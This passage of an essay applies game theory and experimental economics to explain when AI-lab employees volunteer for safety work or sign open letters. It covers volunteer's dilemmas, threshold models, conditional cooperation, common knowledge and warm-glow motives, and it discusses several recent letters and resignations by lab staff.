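The chance that nobody reports is then (c/v)^(n/(n − 1)). Suppose the burden of reporting is a tenth of the benefit each person gets from a report. With two witnesses, each reports with probability 0.9, and the transcript goes unreported 1 per cent of the time. With ten, each reports with probability 0.23, and it goes unreported about 8 per cent of the time. With 200, each reports with probability just over 0.01, and it goes unreported almost 10 per cent of the time. Adding witnesses therefore makes the group less safe, although the failure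 rate never rises above c/v. Each person's expected payoff is v − c however large the group, so on average nobody gains from having colleagues who could have reported instead.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* uses a model of this kind to reach the odd but correct conclusion that failure is less likely when it would do more damage, because a larger v in the formula lowers the chance that nobody volunteers. People should therefore be more willing to report a sign of sabotage than a minor bug, if both take the same effort to report.

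*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested the formula with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, each of whom decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

| Group size | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
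| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 1% | 23% |
| About 100 | 1% | 21% | under 1% | 18% |

The prediction was close for groups of three at the lower cost and badly wrong for large groups. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. The failures were in groups of three, which had no volunteer a third of the time at the lower cost and more than half the time at the higher one. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but each group contained dozens of people deciding separately.

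With practice, people may behave more as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, groups of 2 to 12 people played 20 times. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts, yet larger groups were still more likely to have a volunteer. In another experiment in the same review, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could step forward. About 84 per cent of groups succeeded, two-thirds of them in the last moments. Waiting that long is reasonable when everyone knows the deadline, but people in a lab seldom know when an accident will happen.

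### How group size matters when several people are needed

Nöldeke and Peña studied what happens as a group grows while the threshold stays fixed at a number above one. They proved that, in the best equilibrium available to people who cannot agree on separate roles, adding members reduces each person's probability of contributing, the group's chance of success and everyone's expected payoff. This supports Olson's view of large groups, though the reason is not a shrinking share of the benefit, since v here is the same for everyone in a group of any size.

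In one example, six contributors are needed and c is a fifth of v. A group of 22 can succeed a little under half the time. With a 23rd member, the chance of being pivotal is below one-fifth whatever the others do, so nobody contributes and the group never succeeds.

That collapse does not happen if c is small enough relative to v. When the threshold is six, a group of any size can keep some chance of success if v is at least about 5.7c. For the letter that needs 40 signatures, v must be at least 14c in a lab of 200, and 16c is enough in a lab of any size. Growth in the lab would therefore do little harm to the letter's chances, as long as 40 signatures still impressed management.

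People in a large lab might not contribute, because one signature is unlikely to make the difference. If management responds only when a fifth of the staff sign, a lab of 2,000 needs 400 signatures. In the most favourable case, v must be about 45c for signing to be worthwhile, and in a lab of 20,000 it must be about 140c. Palfrey and Rosenthal had observed that equilibria in which people contribute with some probability "disappear" as the number of players grows.

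*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) works out how fast the threshold can rise with group size before large unorganised groups fail. In its model, contributing is a greater burden for some people than for others, and nobody knows how great it is for anyone else. The dividing line is n^(2/3), where n is the size of the group, so it rises fourfold when the group becomes eight times as large. If the threshold grows more slowly than that, very large groups can succeed almost every time without any organisation. If it grows faster, unorganised groups beyond a certain size never succeed.

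They also proposed a simple way to organise. An organiser asks all members whether they would be willing to contribute. If fewer than k say yes, nobody has to do anything. If k or more do, the organiser picks exactly k of them at random. Each person picked knows that k − 1 others have also been picked, so her contribution is pivotal and she will make it if the cost to her is less than v. The scheme needs no coercion or payment.

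Willing people can still free-ride when the organiser first asks, by saying no in the hope that enough others will say yes. The method therefore also fails eventually if the threshold grows faster than n^(2/3), but its chance of success declines slowly instead of dropping to zero. Battaglini and Palfrey think it can work well for groups of thousands, which covers the staff of a large AI lab. An organiser who needed 40 people to spend a day testing environments could use it with one short survey.

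### Counting everyone who benefits

So far v has been what the employee herself gains. If she also gives other people's gains a weight of w, as in the linear game, then a result worth s to her personally and b to each of N others has a total value to her of

v = s + w × N × b.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, used this reasoning to explain why people vote. One vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, so voting looks like a waste of time for anyone who counts only her own benefit. One of the three explained in *Voting is Rational After All* (Naked Capitalism, 2008) that the chance of deciding an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, while the total benefit of electing the better candidate is proportional to the population, so the two effects cancel. If a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election and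 the better candidate is worth $50 to each of a million people, the vote is worth $50 to society. With 100 times as many voters and people affected, the chance is a hundredth as large and the total benefit is a hundred times as large, so the vote is still worth $50.

The argument could be stronger in an AI lab, where only a few hundred people can contribute but far more would benefit. Suppose the letter would make the lab adopt a test that lowers the chance of an accident by one in 10,000, and that the accident would cost each of eight billion people $10,000. The test is then worth $8 billion to the world. Even if each colleague has only a 0.1 probability of signing, and an employee's chance of being pivotal is 0.00002, her signature is worth about $160,000. If she weighed strangers' losses at a hundredth of her own, she should still be willing to lose up to $1,600 by signing.

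The answer depends on the stakes. If the accident would cost only a million people $10,000 each, the same signature is worth $20. Concern for others is then not enough reason to sign a letter that is far short of its threshold, though it would be more than enough if about 40 colleagues were likely to sign.

A fall in turnout also makes a tie more likely, which gives the remaining voters more reason to vote. A letter may lack this stabilising effect. If its support falls below the threshold, each signature becomes less likely to matter, so people who sign because they might make the difference have less reason to sign.

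### Problems with the expected-value argument

The estimate of P, the chance of being pivotal, is very sensitive to the assumed probability that each colleague signs. In the 200-employee example, lowering that probability from 0.2 to 0.1 divides P by about 3,600. No employee knows her colleagues well enough to tell those two cases apart, so a calculation from a single guess is of little use.

She can improve her estimate by averaging over the probabilities she considers plausible. If she thinks 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely, her chance of being pivotal is the average of 0.00002 and 0.07, or about 0.035, and signing is worthwhile if v is at least about 28c. If she thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every number of signatures from 0 to 199 is equally likely, and her chance of being pivotal is exactly one in 200. Averaging makes the estimate much more stable, because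 it then depends mainly on how plausible it is that the vote will be close. She has to judge that honestly, though, and an enthusiast for the letter may not. In practice she is also unsure of the threshold, which can raise or lower her chance of being pivotal.

A more serious problem is that the work may do harm. A letter that delays a careful lab could help a careless rival, and a hurried fix to a monitoring system could break it. If an employee thinks the letter has a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if she were sure of the good. If she thinks harm slightly more likely than good, the same concern for eight billion people is a reason not to sign. Large stakes increase both the possible good and the possible harm, so it matters more to judge correctly which is more likely.

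This matters most when one person can act alone. Suppose that 20 employees could each leak a document, that leaking it would be harmful, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 88 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a threshold of agreement reduces the risk. If 40 of 200 employees had to agree, and each had the same independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of a mistaken leak would be less than 1 in 50,000, though colleagues who read the same documents and talk to each other will often share their mistakes. A high threshold is therefore a safeguard when nobody is sure what would help, even though it looks like an obstacle in the volunteer's dilemma.

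Even if the estimate is sound, the employee has to weigh the work against other uses of the same time. An evening spent on a one-in-50,000 chance of deciding something enormous could have gone to a check that would probably find a fault. The cost c should include what the employee could have achieved instead, which could be a great deal for someone who counts benefits to the whole world.

People also probably don't make such calculations. McBride found that participants contributed more when they believed they were more likely to be pivotal, but did not follow the c/v rule. In Kopányi-Peuker's largest group at the lower cost, 21 per cent volunteered. At that rate, the chance that none of a volunteer's 102 fellow group members would volunteer was far below one in a billion. The volunteers did not know the rate, and some may have thought everyone else would hold back. But if participants had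 been weighing their chance of being decisive, they should have been less willing to volunteer among 100 people than among 15, and they were not.

These volunteers could have been counting the benefit to others, as Edlin and colleagues suggest voters do. Suppose a volunteer in a group of 103 values everyone's €10 as much as her own. If she is the only volunteer, she produces €1,030 at a cost of €5, so a chance of about one in 200 of being the only one would be enough to justify volunteering. That would explain some of the volunteering in large groups, but it cannot explain why people contribute when they know the outcome is settled. A writer at Crooked Timber (2005) who had long defended the social argument for voting still wondered why people vote when one side is bound to win. P is then practically zero, so no value of v makes voting worth the effort. An employee who signs a letter that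 already has far more names than it needs must likewise have some other reason.

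## The case that people contribute when they expect others to

A letter that already has far more names than it needs may keep attracting signatures because so many colleagues have signed it. Economists use the term "conditional cooperator" for a person who gives more when she expects others to give more. She is willing to do her share as long as others do theirs, even if she doesn't believe her own contribution will decide anything. If many of a lab's staff are like this, the amount of voluntary safety work depends largely on how much they think others are doing.

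### Asking people what they would give in every case

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether someone is a conditional cooperator. A person who gives a lot in a generous group may be responding to the others, or may always give a lot. To distinguish between these, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give at each level of giving by others. They used the same linear game as Fehr and Gächter's punishment experiment, with groups of four, 20 tokens each and the same returns. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

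Either answer, the single amount or the table, could cost a student money. In each group of four, a die roll determined whose table would count, and the other three gave their single amounts. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6, and the fourth member gave the amount in her table for 6. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by earning a reputation for generosity.

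Half of the students entered larger amounts as the others' average rose. A selfish student would have entered 0 every time, and one who simply valued the group's gains would have had no reason to vary her entries, because a token is worth 1.6 to the group whatever the others give. Fischbacher and Gächter later used the same method with 140 students and found similar proportions.

| What the student's table showed | 44 students | 140 students |
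|---|---|---|
| Gives more as others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Gives nothing whatever others give | 30% | 23% |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| No clear pattern, or something else | 7% | 10% |

Most of the conditional cooperators contributed slightly less than the others' average. In the first experiment, only four of the 22 matched it exactly, and only 12 per cent of the entries from the 22 were above it.

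### Why contributions fall among willing people

This small bias is enough to explain why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter also had their 140 students play ten rounds of the ordinary game, with new partners each time, and paid them to predict what the others would give. Averaged over all the students, the tables came close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average.

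The students gave about 8 tokens each in the first round. If everyone followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, contributions would fall from 8 to 4.4, then 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and settle at about 1.7. The real decline was slower, partly because students changed their expectations gradually. In forming a new expectation, a student gave a weight of about 0.57 to her previous expectation and 0.42 to what she had just seen.

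When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with the students' real tables and this gradual updating, the results closely followed the actual decline. When they assumed instead that everyone matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. So people came to expect less because others were giving less, not because they grew more pessimistic on their own. Free-riders sped up the decline, but it didn't depend on them.

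The tables were only a rough guide to individuals. The correlation between how strongly students responded to others in their tables and how strongly they did so in their actual contributions was 0.39. Still, the tables suggest another explanation for a decline in effort. If engineers held back as much as these students did, a team whose members each began with eight hours of optional checking a month could be down to about two hours each by the fourth month. Their manager might conclude that they had stopped caring, when most of them would have done more if the others had.

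In an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, which Fischbacher and Gächter cite, cooperation resumed after the game was restarted. That is hard to explain if, as Ledyard suggested, players give less once they understand the game. A serious incident at an AI lab may also revive cooperation, by giving everyone a reason to expect that colleagues will make a fresh effort.

### Joining thresholds

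Signing a letter is a yes-or-no choice, unlike deciding how many tokens to give. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled such choices by giving each person a joining threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. A provision threshold is different because it is the total contribution needed to have any effect. A letter may have a provision threshold of 40 signatures, while one employee is willing to sign it first and another will sign only after 150 colleagues have.

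Joining thresholds can reflect personal risk rather than a sense of fairness. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He also expected untenured teachers to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured ones would. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose visa depends on her job probably has a higher threshold for signing a critical letter than a famous researcher whom any lab would hire.

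Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter wrote that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, even though the two crowds differ by only one unit in one person's threshold.

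The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when r(t + 1) equals r(t), at which point everybody who is satisfied with the current turnout has already joined.

Together, the two kinds of threshold can stop a letter that most staff are willing to sign if enough others do. Suppose the letter that needs 40 signatures circulates among 200 staff. Twenty-five have joining thresholds of 0 to 24, one at each number, and the other 175 will each sign once 30 people have. The letter stops at 25 names, 15 short of having any effect. Five more early signatures would have brought in everyone else. Someone who judged opinion in the lab by the number of names would conclude that seven-eighths of the staff were opposed or indifferent. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous"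 to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

An organiser might therefore do better to look for a few people who will go early than to persuade the majority, who may already agree. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the extreme example of a group in which everyone is keen to act but will do so only after one other person has, so nobody acts.

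Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko let people act a little unpredictably, so that a person sometimes joins before her threshold is reached and sometimes holds back or drops out afterwards. At one of their settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 per cent chance of joining at each step. Granovetter's second crowd has two such people, so it is unlikely to stay stuck for long. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's results. In a lab, one person who signs a stalled letter on impulse after a bad meeting could be enough to get others signing again.

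### When everyone's care depends on everyone else's

Expectations matter most under the weakest-link rule, because one person's care is wasted if anybody else is careless. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people played such a game repeatedly. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others were choosing. Everyone's payoff rose with the lowest number in the group, and anyone who chose a higher number earned less than they would have by matching it. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, and everyone is best off when they all choose 7, but the groups sank to 1.

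Suppose each player starts with 60 cents, gains 20 cents for each step in the group's minimum, and pays 10 cents for each step in her own number. If everyone chooses 7, they earn $1.30 each. If everyone chooses 1, they earn 70 cents. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. A player therefore needs to be 50 per cent confident in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confident in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15.

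People who all want the best outcome, and who gain nothing by free-riding, can still end up with the worst. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes this to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players are unsure what the others will do.

Fifteen engineers who each keep one part of a test environment sealed are in a similar position if they can't see each other's work. An engineer who suspects that somebody has left a connection open has little reason to spend a day sealing her own part. A list showing who has finished which check might motivate her more than a lecture on how much safety matters.

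### Why private agreement may produce nothing

Staff may fail to act even when all of them are willing to, because each hides what she thinks or doesn't know what the others know. The economist Timur Kuran called hiding one's views preference falsification. People who dislike a regime say in public that they support it, so everybody overestimates its support, and a small protest can then bring out opposition that nobody knew was there. Macy and Evtushenko mention it among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse were such surprises. An employee who privately thinks her lab is moving too fast, but talks cheerfully about the next launch, makes it harder for colleagues with the same worry to speak.

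Honest conversation doesn't always solve the problem. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) considers a risky task that needs three people. Each of them needs to know that the other two are willing, and also that they know enough to go ahead. People have common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

The game theorist Michael Chwe studied people who learn each other's joining thresholds only from their own contacts. Suppose four engineers, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, will each raise a concern with management if at least three of them do it together. Ana and Cleo have each discussed this with Ben and Dev, but Ana and Cleo haven't talked to each other, and neither have Ben and Dev. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which is enough people. But she doesn't know whether Cleo is willing. If Cleo isn't, Ben knows of only two willing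 people, himself and Ana, and will keep quiet. Dev is in the same position, so Ana can't rely on either of them. The others reason the same way, so nobody speaks, even though all four want to and each knows that enough people are willing.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo had all talked to one another instead, each would know that all three were willing and that the other two knew it too. They could then act without Dev. This would take no more conversations than before, even if Dev still talked to one of the three. Chwe found that cliques, groups in which everyone is in touch with everyone else, create the common knowledge that collective action needs. He also concluded that bandwagon models like Granovetter's overstate how fragile collective action is.

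People on the edge of a network therefore tend to be left out. *Common Knowledge on Networks* found that when a task required common knowledge, the people who took part were central and had contacts who were also in touch with each other. A remote lab employee who knows one person on each of six teams may hear many private worries but never be in a position to act on them.

The idea has experimental support. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 4,111 participants in total, which found that common knowledge increased cooperation by making people less uncertain about what others would do.

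### A model of AI researchers who copy each other

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied similar ideas to AI research. They wanted to know when researchers would follow voluntary ethical guidelines, of which a survey had counted at least 84 sets. Their model has 100 researchers, divided at random into groups of between 1 and 20, which could represent labs, university departments or research teams. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a proposed norm, which costs c, or ignores it. If the proportion of a group that follows the norm reaches a critical level, p*, the group is safe. Otherwise there is a probability r that everyone in it loses a fraction m of their endowment. The expected payoffs are:

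| | Enough of the group follow the norm | Too few do |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| She ignores it | 1 | 1 − rm |

Researchers decide what to do by copying each other rather than by calculating. From time to time, one compares her payoff with that of another chosen at random, and the better the other has done, the more likely she is to copy him. Occasionally someone switches at random.

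In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, the norm spread more easily when following it cost less, when people thought failure more likely or more damaging, and when groups were smaller. It also generally spread more easily when a smaller proportion of the group had to take part. Even when the cost was low, the norm didn't always spread. For many settings of the model, the population could settle either into a mixture of people who followed the norm and people who ignored it, or into a state where almost everyone ignored it.

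The most surprising result was that the norm spreads less easily in larger groups. Within any one group, people who ignore the norm always do better by c, so it can spread only if people who follow it are more often in groups that succeed. A researcher in a group of one guarantees success by following the norm, but in a very large group she barely affects the outcome. Suppose half the population follows the norm, half of each group must follow it for the group to succeed, and rm is 0.5. Then following the norm pays on average if c is below about 0.19 in groups of five and below about 0.09 in groups of 20.

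That calculation is the rule P × v ≥ c from the threshold game, with rm in place of v. So the finding about small groups comes from people's chance of being pivotal, not from a wish to match others. The copying does support the conditional explanation, because it lets a success in one group change behaviour in the next. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest starting agreements in small groups that people choose to join, and asking for one modest thing at a time. A lab that followed this advice would ask a few teams to agree on a standard for testing environments before trying to write one for the whole company.

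LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since the researchers in their model respond to the risk they perceive. Overstating it seems unwise in a lab, where staff who discovered the exaggeration might discount the next warning. The model has no data behind it, and LaCroix and Mohseni present its results as tentative hypotheses.

### Letters and a resignation

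The clearest cascade at an AI lab, though it had little to do with safety precautions, came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Three days later, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the number soon passed 700. Signing became safer as the list grew, because the company couldn't function without so many of its staff. Not signing also became more conspicuous. But Microsoft had offered the signers jobs, and many of them owned shares whose value was at risk, so some would have signed whatever their colleagues did.

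In "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter from February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. To make it easier for people to be counted, the organisers let them sign anonymously after verifying where they worked. Someone who feared her manager's reaction could therefore still help to meet a colleague's threshold for joining, because the colleague needed to know only how many people had signed. The organisers wrote that the pressure on the companies worked only if staff didn't know where the others stood, which is an argument about common knowledge.

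*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more signatories, from more companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. It appeared on 28 July, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A copy from 29 July lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan put the total above 1,200 that day. Because there were so many names so soon, the organisers had probably collected most of them privately before publishing, so the first signers would not have had to stand alone in public.

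John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". On this view, a signature is useful even if the government does nothing, and even the thousandth can help show people how widely others share the concern. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a reason for signing that resembles conditional cooperation between companies. He wrote that slowing down would give people more time but that no actor was willing to stop alone.

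The total can't show how many people signed because others had. A thousand people who would each have gone first would produce the same list as a thousand who waited for one another. It would help to distinguish these cases if we knew the order in which people signed and what they had heard about the count at the time.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is better evidence that people respond to each other, because there is a record of what happened next. Coxon, a researcher, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that they had all been saying this and that "it's just public-facing now". A group chat can give its members common knowledge of each other's worries, as Chwe's cliques do, but people outside it don't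 learn of them. Coxon's posts reached people inside and outside such chats at the same time.

Within days, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a Google DeepMind employee had issued their own public warnings. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". This is what Kuran's account would predict.

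However, the same people had other reasons to speak. Employees at several labs had been meeting since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Coxon said the incident had increased his own fears. If an event alarms everybody, many people may speak out in the same week without influencing one another. The timing suggests that Coxon prompted at least some of the statements, but the July incident could have prompted others without him.

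Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an attempt to make cooperation less dependent on such moments. It aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin urged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. A lasting organisation could ask members privately what they would do if enough others agreed, then share the results with all of them. That would help with the problems of going first and of common knowledge.

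### Cheap signatures and hidden work

This evidence from letters may not carry over to safety work. Signing takes a few minutes and everyone can see it, whereas testing an environment properly can take days and nobody may ever know. Someone could sign every letter and never do any optional checking. The New York Times report mentions AI workers who joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

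The objection is largely right, and *Pacing the Frontier* illustrates it well. As Nolan notes, the statement does not call for any company to slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it along with several of the company's other founders, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her boss. Only 76 personal comments accompanied the 1,171 names. Most signers seem not to have wanted to write even a paragraph of explanation, though the organisers may not have published every comment. LaCroix and Mohseni admit a similar weakness in their model, which assumes that people who say they will follow a norm go on to do so.

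Coxon gave up his job, which is a much stronger sign of conviction than a signature. But he is one person, and having left, he can no longer do careful work inside the lab.

The better evidence about hidden work comes from the students in Zurich. Their contributions were anonymous and cost them real money, yet most of them gave more when they expected others to. They did this without knowing who had given what, since Fischbacher and Gächter told them only their group's total after each round. But they needed that total, and people in a lab rarely have one for optional precautions. An engineer has to guess how much checking her colleagues do, and a long list of signatures may mislead her because it reflects what they worry about rather than how they spend their time.

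A lab could find out whether its staff are conditional cooperators, people who contribute when they expect others to, by publishing how many of them do voluntary safety work. Suppose it told everyone who owns a training environment that 80 per cent of owners had run an optional test that month. If the owners are conditional cooperators, more of the remaining 20 per cent would run it the following month. If the announced figure were 15 per cent, some of the owners who had run the test would probably stop.

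## The case that safety work rewards those who do it

Some engineers would keep testing their environments even if they knew that hardly anyone else did. They might enjoy hunting for flaws, or feel bad about skipping the job. Everyone at a lab benefits from a safer model, but only the person who found the flaw gets the satisfaction of finding it and can take credit for it in a job interview.

The engineer who gave up 1 unit for a day of extra checking and got 0.2 back would break even with a private reward worth 0.8. That reward could come from a clear conscience, an interesting problem, a publication, the respect of her peers or a better next job. Any of these can act as one of Olson's selective incentives, and no manager has to design it. The reward does not necessarily shrink as the lab grows, so a large group can keep its volunteers. Private rewards could also explain why people sign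 a letter that already has more than enough names, since only those who sign can say that they did.

### Giving for its own sake

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, built this idea into the theory of giving. He suggested that people may give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the "warm glow" of having given, as well as from concern for the cause. In his model, a person's utility depends on what she keeps for herself, the total amount of the public good and, separately, the size of her own gift. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analyzed the simpler case of a pure altruist, who cares about the total but not about who provides it, so other people's gifts can replace her own.

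Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a formula that covers both kinds of giver:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here x is what the person keeps, G is the total given by everyone and g is her own gift. The weight α measures how much she cares about the total, and β measures the warm glow. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less to her utility than the one before.

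Suppose an employee has 20 spare hours a month to divide between safety work and her own interests. The table shows how many hours she would volunteer if she were a pure altruist (α = 0.5, β = 0), gave both motives equal weight (α = β = 0.25), or cared only about the warm glow (α = 0, β = 0.5).

| Hours her colleagues volunteer | Pure altruist | Both motives | Warm glow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
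| 10 | 5 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 6.9 | 10 |

The three employees behave the same way when nobody else volunteers. Once their colleagues together volunteer 20 hours, the pure altruist stops, while the employee with both motives still does most of what she did before. So in a large lab, the people who keep volunteering may be mainly those who get something out of it themselves.

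The difference is sharpest when the lab moves work from one person to another. Suppose her colleagues are doing 10 hours and her manager transfers two of her spare hours to a colleague, who spends them on safety checks. The pure altruist cuts her own volunteering from 5 hours to 3, so the total stays at 15. The employee with both motives cuts hers by only about one hour, so the total rises. Andreoni similarly concluded that other people's gifts would only partly displace the gifts of someone who values her own giving.

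This replacement depends on diminishing returns. In the linear game, every hour was worth the same to the group, so a pure altruist would have had no reason to do less when others did more.

### How strong is the warm glow?

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested the two motives on 85 students in Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire, and let the student spend some of a $40 or $46 budget on books for the child. A foundation also gave a fixed sum, and the students knew nobody else would give the child books. Decisions were anonymous unless a student chose to receive an acknowledgement from the Red Cross, so reputation could have had little effect.

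The researchers then raised the foundation's gift by $6 and cut the student's money by $6. A pure altruist would give exactly $6 less. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, students gave about 97 cents less for each extra dollar from the foundation, which is close to pure altruism. When it rose from $28 to $34, they gave only 82 cents less. The warm glow therefore seems to matter more when others are already giving a lot, although the evidence that the two figures differ was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

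On average, about 3 per cent of the students' concern for giving was for the warm glow and the rest was for the child's books. Of the students, 37 behaved as pure altruists, 33 had both motives and 8 cared only about the glow. These results count against the view that people mostly give for their own satisfaction, but the experiment made each student solely responsible for a particular child, a setting very favourable to altruism. From their estimates, the researchers calculated that once others had given more than about $62, the warm glow would be practically the only reason to give an extra dollar. An employee with hundreds of colleagues may be closer to that situation than to the students'.

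The warm glow also fails to explain why the conditional cooperators in Zurich gave more when others gave more, since nobody does that in the formula above. Guilt could explain it if people feel guilty about doing less than their colleagues, but then the private reward depends on what others do, which makes the explanation hard to distinguish from conditional cooperation.

### Hiring people who value the mission

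An employer can raise the amount of voluntary work by choosing whom it hires. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who can't observe effort but can see whether a project succeeds. The probability of success equals the employee's effort, e, which costs her e²/2. She receives a bonus b if the project succeeds, and she also values success itself at θ because she believes in the mission. Her best choice is

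e = b + θ.

Purpose and pay are therefore interchangeable as sources of effort. If success is worth π to the employer, more than the θ it is worth to the employee, and she has no good outside offer, the employer does best to offer a bonus of (π − θ)/2. When π is 0.6, an employee who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while one who values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

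Purpose can still matter to staff at AI labs that pay high salaries. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a mission-driven employer has to pay more when profit-seeking rivals compete for its staff, but its bonus can still be lower than theirs by θ. People in the model also end up working for employers who share their idea of the mission, because matched pairs produce more than mismatched ones. If the employer's mission changes, staff who joined for the old one lose some of their motivation.

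Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, add that an employer can change what its staff care about. Their main example is West Point, the US military academy, which cuts new cadets' hair, puts them in uniform and drills them until they think of themselves above all as officers. In their model, someone who identifies with an organisation feels worse the further she falls short of what a good member would do. If skipping the day of checking made our engineer feel 0.9 units worse about herself, she would do the checking even though nobody would know if she skipped it. Akerlof and Kranton call identity the "ideal motivator" where effort is hard to observe or reward, as it is for most precautions in a lab.

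Neither theory is specifically about safety, though. Someone who joins a lab because she wants a careful company to build powerful AI first may spend her extra hours on the next launch. Akerlof and Kranton also allow for people who identify with their workgroup rather than the whole organisation. An engineer who takes pride in how quickly her team releases products might feel no loss when she skips a test.

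### What people in the labs say

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it much harder to publish research on security and privacy, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". This fits Besley and Ghatak's account of people moving to employers who share their idea of the mission. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most impact at a company training large models. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he looked forward to some "fun research projects".

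Joe Carlsmith's reasons were mixed too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described his move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. When a reader raised the conflict of interest in owning Anthropic shares, he replied that he planned to accept them for now. He wanted to be able to donate more, but he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family.

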